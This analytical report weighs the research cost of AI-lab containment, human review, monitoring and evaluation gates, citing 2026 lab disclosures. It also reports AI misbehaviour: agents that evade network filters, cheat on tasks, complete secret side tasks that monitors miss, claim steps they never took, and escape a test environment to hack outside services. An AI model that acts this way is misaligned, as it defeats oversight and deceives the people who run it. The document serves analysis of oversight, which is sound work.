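Agents often can't list in advance the software they will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code, and in 31% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. A company that blocks the internet can keep a mirror, an internal copy of the public package collections. Agents then get common packages without delay, perhaps faster than from the internet. If a package is missing, the agent must either wait for someone to add it or write a substitute. Under the draft standard, everything from outside first goes to a separate staging area for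 automatic screening, and people review whatever it flags, including false alarms.

Blocking the network can also change the result of an experiment. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference fixes for software bugs, all of which should pass. Eleven received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. An agent that sees a correct fix fail may spend hours looking for a fault in it, and a model in training may learn to avoid the right answer. Amazon's engineers now test each task's reference solution under the same restrictions before training starts, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task.

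A company can also withhold credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM in which the agent sees only placeholders. When the agent contacts an approved service, a program outside the microVM swaps the placeholder for the real key. This adds little time to a request, but someone has to specify which service each key belongs to. If the agent tries to reach a site not on the approved list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to allow it. An agent that tried thirty unlisted sites one after another could lose an hour. Partial restrictions would add less delay, but they leave gaps. Ghosh cites OpenAI's report of a research agent that got around a network filter by sending its messages through the system that looks up website addresses.

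Some software doesn't work in a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) reports 23 tests of what coding agents can do inside five microVM sandboxes for Apple computers. The best two sandboxes passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12. These counts don't show how much time a sandbox adds, because a failed test matters only to agents that need the missing function.

The draft standard restricts work on a company's most sensitive models more than other research. The weights of these models stay in enclaves, isolated parts of the network where every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs. Agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined machines that accept code without a full human review. An agent trying a new training method on a small model would therefore keep most of its speed, but one studying the inner workings of the company's best model would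 have to wait for tests and a signature each time it changed its code.

Enclaves can also make clusters smaller. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection prevents anyone from copying the weights out quickly. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that a company could instead carry training updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. If a company has to move a run from two equal sites to one, the run has half as many chips and could take twice as long.

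### Rebuilding once and running slower afterwards

Moving research into a restricted environment takes one-off engineering time to set up mirrors, divide credentials, rewrite programs that expect an internet connection and find the restrictions that don't work. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the service applied the block. Yan and colleagues document 41 operational problems with their service, along with the causes and fixes.

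The ongoing delay is the time each later experiment loses. Suppose research goes at half speed for four weeks while engineers rebuild the company's workflows, and then everything takes 2% longer. The rebuilding delays research by two weeks. The ongoing delay reaches one week after a year and exceeds the rebuilding delay only after about two years. A company that measured only the first month would greatly overestimate the lasting slowdown, and one that measured a single experiment a year later would miss the two weeks lost to rebuilding, which would still be the larger delay. If the company tightened its sandboxes every few months, it would lose much of the rebuilding time again with each change.

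AI companies can do some of the rebuilding in advance so that it doesn't hold up research. The task force behind the draft standard wants companies to be able to reach the strictest level within six months of deciding to do so. To manage that, they would need to start on secure buildings and new hardware years earlier, which costs money but does not delay current experiments.

### What RAND's security levels say about productivity

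RAND's five levels are cumulative, and each is meant to protect a model's weights from a more capable attacker than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve.

RAND expects isolation to interfere seriously with research at Level 4, which requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. RAND does not quantify the lost productivity in its discussion of the levels.

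The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures at levels 4 and 5 that would most hurt productivity and collaboration. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought a company could impose these limits without much effect on legitimate work, while others expected them to harm it severely. RAND suggests that better interfaces could relieve part of the conflict between security and productivity by letting people use a model without being able to copy it.

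Protecting research ideas is likely to disrupt work more than protecting weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to the techniques that make models better, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They expect the first two levels to add very little burden. The top two could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and they do not quantify that burden in their summary either.

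The main principle of the 2026 framework is compartmentalisation, which means that each person or system gets only the information it needs. Unlike limits on travel, this matters for agents, because those in separate compartments could not read each other's results and would probably duplicate more work.

RAND designed these levels to stop thieves, so a company might adopt them even if it trusted its agents completely. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and they expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against spies. A company that had already isolated its research from spies would therefore lose less additional time by containing its agents than one that started with an open network.

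## Human review and approval

People at AI companies also check agents' work in three main ways. They approve an action before the agent takes it, review code before it joins the company's shared codebase, and examine transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) that an automated monitor has flagged. Agents have to stop and wait for approval, but they can often keep working while someone reviews their code, and reviews of flagged transcripts rarely delay them.

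### Approving an action before it happens

When a coding agent wants to run a command that its settings don't already allow, it stops and shows the command to the person in charge of the session, who can allow it, refuse it or suggest something else. Deciding may take only a few seconds, so the wait depends mostly on how soon the person looks at the screen. If an agent asks ten times during a task, the waits add up to less than two minutes when the person answers each request within ten seconds, but more than three hours when the person takes twenty minutes to notice each one.

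Agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. A request that is holding up a long experiment can therefore wait behind a trivial one.

Some approvals concern much larger steps. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company might also reserve other decisions for people, such as whether to approve an expensive training run or weaken the oversight of agents. Reviewers must consider a whole proposal, sometimes with the results of tests on the model. These decisions are too rare to account for much of the agents' daily waiting, but each one can hold up many people and machines.

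### What 80% idle time means

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's own workforce, reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. The figure covers interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from quicker human answers. If the agent is idle 80% of the time, it works for only two hours of a ten-hour session, so removing all the waiting can make the session at most five times as fast. Making the agent ten times as fast would help far less, because the eight hours of waiting would remain and the session would still last 8.2 hours.

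A company that removed all the waiting would probably speed up its agents' work by less than five times. The agents would use about five times as much computing per hour, and the company might not have enough processors. The 80% may also include long waits that delay the work very little. For example, if an agent works for three hours and finishes at six in the evening, and its session stays open until someone looks at the result at nine the next morning, the agent has been idle for 83% of the session.

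Agents can also be idle because one researcher has opened too many sessions to attend to. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the researcher's attention before it can continue. Five sessions fill the researcher's time completely. If the researcher opens twenty, each session gets its 3 minutes once an hour, so its agent works for 12 minutes in every 60 and is idle 80% of the time. The researcher still handles 20 requests an hour, as with five sessions, so the other fifteen add idle time but no output. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether it matters to the business how busy the agents are, and in this example it doesn't.

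How much a safety check slows the work then depends on how much attention it takes. If checking that the agent's next step is safe takes one of the 3 minutes, dropping the check would let the researcher with twenty sessions handle 30 requests an hour, a gain of 50%. If the check takes only ten seconds, dropping it would gain about 6%. In both cases, the idle share is 80% before the check is dropped.

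Anthropic's employees run many agents at once. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to the Korean summary. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, notes that the six-to-one ratio excludes fleets of fully autonomous agents. Those fleets presumably spend much less time waiting for people, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to all of the company's automated work.

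### Steering and safety approval

The 80% combines waits for direction with waits for permission, and Anthropic has not published the split. The possible gain from removing safety approvals varies greatly with it. In a ten-hour session with eight idle hours, removing only the safety approvals and leaving every other wait unchanged would have these effects:

| Share of waiting due to safety approval | Time saved | Session becomes |
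|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 hours | 1.09 times as fast |
| 25% | 2 hours | 1.25 times as fast |
| 50% | 4 hours | 1.67 times as fast |
| 100% | 8 hours | 5 times as fast |

The available evidence suggests that much of the waiting is for steering, meaning instructions about what to do next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject, so the waiting depends partly on who directs the agent. However, these users came from many occupations, and AI researchers may divide the decisions differently.

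People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which also suggests steering. OpenAI described the interventions as evidence that agents still need "significant human steering". It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. This share doesn't measure delay, though, because a researcher might correct an agent while it is still working, which causes no wait, or might not answer its question until the next morning.

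Agents already seem to need less steering. Anthropic reports that its employees corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over the year before its report, even on the most complex work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

### Reviewing code before it is merged

When a person reviews a code change, they see the lines the agent added or removed and a description of what the change is meant to do. The change can't enter the shared codebase until it passes review, but the agent can work on something else in the meantime. Review therefore slows research only when another task depends on the change, such as an experiment that needs a fix to shared training software.

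It is harder to establish how long changes wait for review than how much there is to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours at 250 words a minute to read everything their agents write in a week. Someone who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it. The estimate covers all the agents' output, much of which never becomes code for the shared codebase. A large project can produce far more. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the agents produced 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimated that reading all of them would take roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work.

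Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. After the eightfold rise in merged code, an engineer who used to spend four hours a week on review would need 32 hours to read it all as carefully.

People seem to be reading less closely instead. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people were making fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because good code needs fewer of them, but statements from inside AI companies fit the trend. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at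 a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews do the routine checking and people step in only for exceptions.

Less reading has not obviously made the code worse. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents at the same rate as code written by people, though this only counts problems that someone noticed. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the automated reviewer adds protection, but it would still have missed the other two thirds. Both results concern ordinary mistakes and don't show how well engineers or the automated reviewer would detect deliberate sabotage.

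### Examining flagged transcripts

Transcript review normally happens after the agent has acted, so it doesn't delay the work. At Anthropic, monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues take these figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply a higher review rate for its coding agents, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 transcripts.

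Pistillo and colleagues divide the response time into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent producing it, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. At OpenAI, monitors check a whole conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. Staff are then expected to establish that an alert is a false alarm or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes of the alert.

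In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began. A faster monitor and an immediate review could have saved at most 18 minutes. Pausing the run 30 minutes after the flag would have stopped it about two hours sooner.

Pausing agents more readily would waste research time whenever the alarm was false. If Anthropic stopped every flagged agent until a person had checked it, and each agent waited half an hour, the 100,000 weekly flags would take up 50,000 agent-hours. With about 30,000 agents working at any one time, the company has roughly 5 million agent-hours a week, so the pauses would use about 1% of them. But if each transcript took 15 minutes to read, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a week, the full working time of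 625 people, or about a sixth of Anthropic's staff. Keeping the wait to half an hour would require even more reviewers, because a queue grows quickly when reviewers have no spare time.

A serious incident could produce a surge of flags. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags that people review at 50 a week, which would take 100 weeks. The example assumes that a person must review every flag. In an ordinary week, Anthropic's AI filters send people only one flag in 2,000, and at that rate 5,000 more flags would add two or three transcripts for people to read. The filters would help much less if the incident were real and most of the flags were serious.

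Anthropic's reviewers could also probably do more than their current 50 a week in an emergency. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take 1,250 hours, so about 31 people working full time could finish in a week. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. The backlog would delay research if a company stopped all the affected agents until people had finished reading, but would mainly increase the risk of further harm if the company let them continue.

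### Letting AI review AI

Companies shorten these waits by having AI do more of the reviewing. Anthropic described an "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI described a similar system for Codex in April. An AI reviewer decides whether an individual action may go ahead, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person. In the earlier example, ten requests that each waited twenty minutes added more than three hours. An AI reviewer that answered each request in five seconds and passed one of the ten to a person would cut the total to about 21 minutes.

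To save attention, some Anthropic employees also have agents sort other agents' requests, or use one agent to review another's output. Setting up and supervising these arrangements takes time too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and that it was 29% among infrastructure staff.

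AI reviewers may miss the same flaws as the agents they check. If a person and a model each miss one flaw in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent's model and overlooks the same things, it may catch nothing that the agent missed. Replacing a person with another model can therefore weaken the review even if the model catches more flaws on its own than the person does.

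People may also lose the ability to step in when the AI reviewer fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. In another experiment, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that human approval at the end of the process may add delay without much independent judgement.

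Companies know little about how well their human reviewers perform. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security uses a similar test, adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. The test need not take much time. Five planted transcripts a week would add 10% to the number that Anthropic's reviewers read, and no agent would have to wait for the result.

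### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for the people who direct the agents. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model trains. The work may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The people responsible then explain it to the auditors without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

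They must show a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work. Good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results is enough. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the field. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone in the group understands each important part.

Work continues normally until a group fails. Its members must then stop development and any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. A group that fails repeatedly loses permission to release its work and must withdraw affected releases and adopt further safeguards.

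Because the auditors examine only a sample, the average delay could be small. Suppose they audit one contribution in twenty, each audit takes half a working day, and one audited group in five fails and needs five more days to fix the problems. The average delay is then 0.075 of a working day per contribution, or 36 minutes. That adds less than 1% to a contribution that takes ten working days. A failed audit of a change to the company's main training run could cause far more delay, because other teams would also have to wait.

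Preparing for an audit could take longer than the audit itself. Researchers wouldn't know in advance which work the auditors would choose, so they would have a reason to study more of what their agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a benefit and cite an earlier experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked them more carefully. But researchers wouldn't be directing agents while they studied this work, and records of audit delays would not include that time.

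### Is human review the bottleneck?

Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck holds only if people review more slowly than Claude writes and the company keeps making the work wait for them. Even slow reviewers can't hold up research if their review is optional. The reading estimates leave little doubt that people are slower, but less of the work now waits for them. Monitors check almost all transcripts without a person, AI reviewers approve individual actions, and some researchers no longer read the code.

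The 80% idle figure is still good evidence that human attention is scarce, but it doesn't show that safety review uses most of that attention. The evidence on planning decisions and interventions suggests that steering uses a large share. Agents have also freed some attention. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding the sessions.

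Code review is the most plausible bottleneck today, since Anthropic says it is one there. The delay will depend more on the company's rules than on how fast people can read. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it did not say which decisions. Agents would spend hardly any more time waiting if the requirement covered only a few large training runs, but they could soon propose changes faster than people could approve them if it covered every change to how a model trains.

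## Evaluation gates before training, internal use and release

People review agents' work every day, but an evaluation gate acts only when a company has a new model or wants to train one further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives enough dates to follow one model through its gates. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes about a model.)

### From training to release

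While Mythos Preview was in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of its transcripts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers read the results at many points during training. They found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it cheat on a task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These checks ran alongside training, so they mainly used computing power and researchers' attention.

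The first blocking gate came when Anthropic had a version ready for its own staff. With earlier models, employees could use such a version as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. This time Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers. They ran about a dozen sets of tests at the same time, mostly of the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. An automated auditor put the model in staged situations, other tests replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders then read a single recommendation and lifted the block. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

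The later tests could delay only the release. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran their own tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided how the results changed the company's risk assessment. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and gave the model only to selected partners for cyber defence. It had also kept improving the model during those six weeks, so the testing itself took less time than that.

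OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with alignment tests that blocked internal use, then a period of restricted use before more staff could run the model as a coding agent. OpenAI has not said how long either step took. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for a model with critical cyber capabilities during development as well as before release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model might have such capabilities. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by "several weeks", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

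A gate can also come before a larger training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence that the model was aligned. The run restarted on 28 August, after more than two weeks.

Google DeepMind's published policy covers how often to test but not how long a test should last. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines processing power with the efficiency of the training method. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research.

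| Gate | What waits | What continues | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | Usually nothing | Training and research | Throughout training |
| Tests before a larger training run | That run | Smaller runs and other research | More than two weeks at OpenAI in August 2026 |
| Tests before internal use | Agents' switch to the new model | Research with the old model | 24 hours for Mythos Preview |
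| Tests before release | Customers | Research with the new model | At most 42 days after internal use began for Mythos Preview |
| Outside testing | The release, if anything | Research with the new model | Days to weeks |

### Why the gate before internal use matters most

Delaying a model's release does not stop the company from using it for research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced who else could use it. A company may also use a model for research and never release it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Only a gate before internal use could have delayed research with that model.

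Even that gate doesn't stop research, because agents can carry on with the old model. Suppose research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the company holds the new model back for H days. The research loses (r − 1)H days of progress, measured at the old pace. At the new pace, it takes (r − 1)H/r days to make up this loss, so:

Delay = H × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 24-hour hold delays research by 4 hours and a ten-day hold delays it by 1.7 days. If the new model doubles the pace, the delay is half the length of the hold. The same test therefore delays research more when the model is more capable, but the company also has more reason to run the test.

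Work that needs the new model has to wait until the hold ends. This includes experiments on how the new model behaves and projects that use its answers to train its successor. If that work is on the critical path, the successor arrives later by the full length of the hold.

A period of restricted use can delay research more than the test before it. Suppose a new model makes each agent's research 20% faster, but the company holds it back for a day of testing and then lets only a tenth of its agents use it for two weeks. The test delays research by 4 hours, and the restriction delays it by about two days. Not knowing the length of OpenAI's restricted period may therefore matter more than not knowing the length of its alignment tests.

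These delays are small compared with the time between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 75 days after Astra's release. A one-day hold would take up 1.3% of that interval if all research stopped, and about 0.2% if agents kept working with a slightly slower model. If new models arrived every two weeks, that share would be about five times as large, so growth models treat a fixed delay per generation separately.

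GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its policy's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Before such a model is released, a company's agents may have been using it for weeks to build the next one.

### What one day of testing missed

Anthropic's 24-hour test found no sign that an early version of Mythos Preview was pursuing hidden goals of its own. The test also found that this version was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

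Anthropic gives four reasons. The automated auditor could not convincingly simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample. A small group of testers could not put the model in as many situations as the whole company later did, and the short window encouraged them to look for the most blatant failures.

If a rare behaviour occurs independently in a share p of test runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n ≈ 3/p. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes, so testers would need about 30,000 similar episodes for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If each episode took an hour and 3,000 ran at once, the test would take ten hours.

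More processors would therefore have helped testers find rare behaviour in short sessions, but not a failure that appears only after an agent has worked on one task for two days, because a 24-hour test would end first. A longer hold would leave time for such sessions, but the testers would still have to invent realistic work for the model. Limited use under close monitoring gives the model real work and lets some research go ahead, but the model could do damage before anyone notices. OpenAI's combination of a blocking test and a restricted period looks sensible, though how much it delays research depends on how long the test and the restricted period last, which is unpublished.

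### What sets a gate's minimum length

When tests run side by side, the gate takes as long as the slowest test, plus the time people need to read the results and decide. If eleven tests take two hours and the twelfth takes twenty, speeding up the first eleven doesn't shorten the gate.

The slowest tests usually involve people. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a task with a model's help, and experts judge how much the model improved their work. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhDs tried to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and experts assessed whether these would work. Because such trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through training. The trials could then run while the company finished the model, instead of adding time afterwards. However, the final model may be more dangerous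 than the snapshot. Anthropic compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that their risky capabilities were similar.

Automation has greatly shortened transcript review, because AI reviewers can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts in parallel while training continues. Companies can also test a new model on past tasks instead of waiting for new ones to accumulate. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex and found about 53% fewer signs of serious misbehaviour than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

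But faster tests are less useful if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. By examining Mythos Preview's internal workings, Anthropic estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. Running the same test more often can't fix this, so a company may have to spend time making its tests more realistic.

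Some tests need so much computation that their length depends on how many processors are available. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The search would take about three days on 10,000 A100s and 29 days on 1,000. A company can therefore shorten the gate by moving chips from research to testing, which replaces wall-clock delay with compute overhead. It can also release the model before the search is complete, and OpenAI planned to keep searching after the release.

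Failed tests add time too, because the company has to fix the problem and test again. Suppose each round of tests takes d days, each fix takes f days, and every round fails with the same probability, p. On average there are p/(1 − p) failed rounds before one succeeds, so the average length of the gate is:

d + (d + f) × p/(1 − p)

If each test takes one day, each fix takes three days and a model has a 25% chance of failing each test, the gate takes an average of 2.3 days. Halving the testing time would save only about 0.7 days, because the fixes would take just as long. A fix can also undo an earlier one, so OpenAI tests new models on the jailbreaks it found in previous rounds.

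Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. After its 24-hour hold, Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot to catch such mistakes early. A rehearsal takes more compute but doesn't delay the finished model.

Companies also need new tests when a model outgrows the old ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI also wrote two of its alignment tests only after Astra had finished training. A company can avoid waiting for a new test by writing it during training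 instead of starting when the model is ready to use.

### How much time outside testers get

Outside testers often get less time than the companies. In July 2026, some told Axios that they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. If ten groups equally shared a connection that allowed 10,000 test runs a day, each group would need 30 days to complete the 30,000 runs in the earlier example.

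Building the tests is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to compete with foreign governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days under competitive pressure. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can explain some of the reduction, but it doesn't give human testers two months to think of new ways to misuse a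 model.

These accounts come from interviews, and companies don't publish the hours each outside group gets. Companies also grant access voluntarily, so a tester who complains risks losing it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side".

Some outside reviews take longer because companies don't wait for them. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed. If Anthropic had kept its own agents from using the model for those 29 days, and the model made research 20% faster, the review would have delayed research by about five days.

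In a later review, published on 8 May, METR examined the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research since its release. A reviewer deciding before the release could not have used the second kind of evidence.

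Outside testers can also examine models while a company's own staff use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any company's release date. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants testing to start during training. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Testing during training could give outsiders more time without lengthening any gate, but companies would have to share unfinished models.

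### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws for large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers.

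New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because these audits are annual, they need not delay any particular model.

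None of the three laws sets a minimum testing time or requires a developer to get the state's permission before using a model. But the US government has interrupted access to models by other means. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to the two models, which it had already launched, on 12 June 2026 after a federal export-control directive.

State law can still indirectly make a developer wait. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promises a test before internal use, the developer has a legal reason to hold the model until the test is finished. But the developer writes the framework and can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

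## What the training pauses and restrictions of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training in 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Neither company has said how long this delayed its models. But OpenAI published figures on what it used its processors for when it restricted one model, which are the best available measurement of how research responds to a sudden new control.

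### OpenAI's summer by date

Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored the service with many more restrictions.

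The shutdown mattered because models often need containers to run the code they write during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

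During this period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its staff used the time to attack their research environments to find weaknesses and to extend monitoring to more runs.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments because of early evidence about the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI had held back finished models before, including GPT-2 in 2019, but according to the newsletter mtslive, it had never announced limits on internal use and further training.

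By 18 August, engineers had still not moved many Astra workloads to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so other Astra research was generally delayed longer. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest planned reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August.

### Where the processors went

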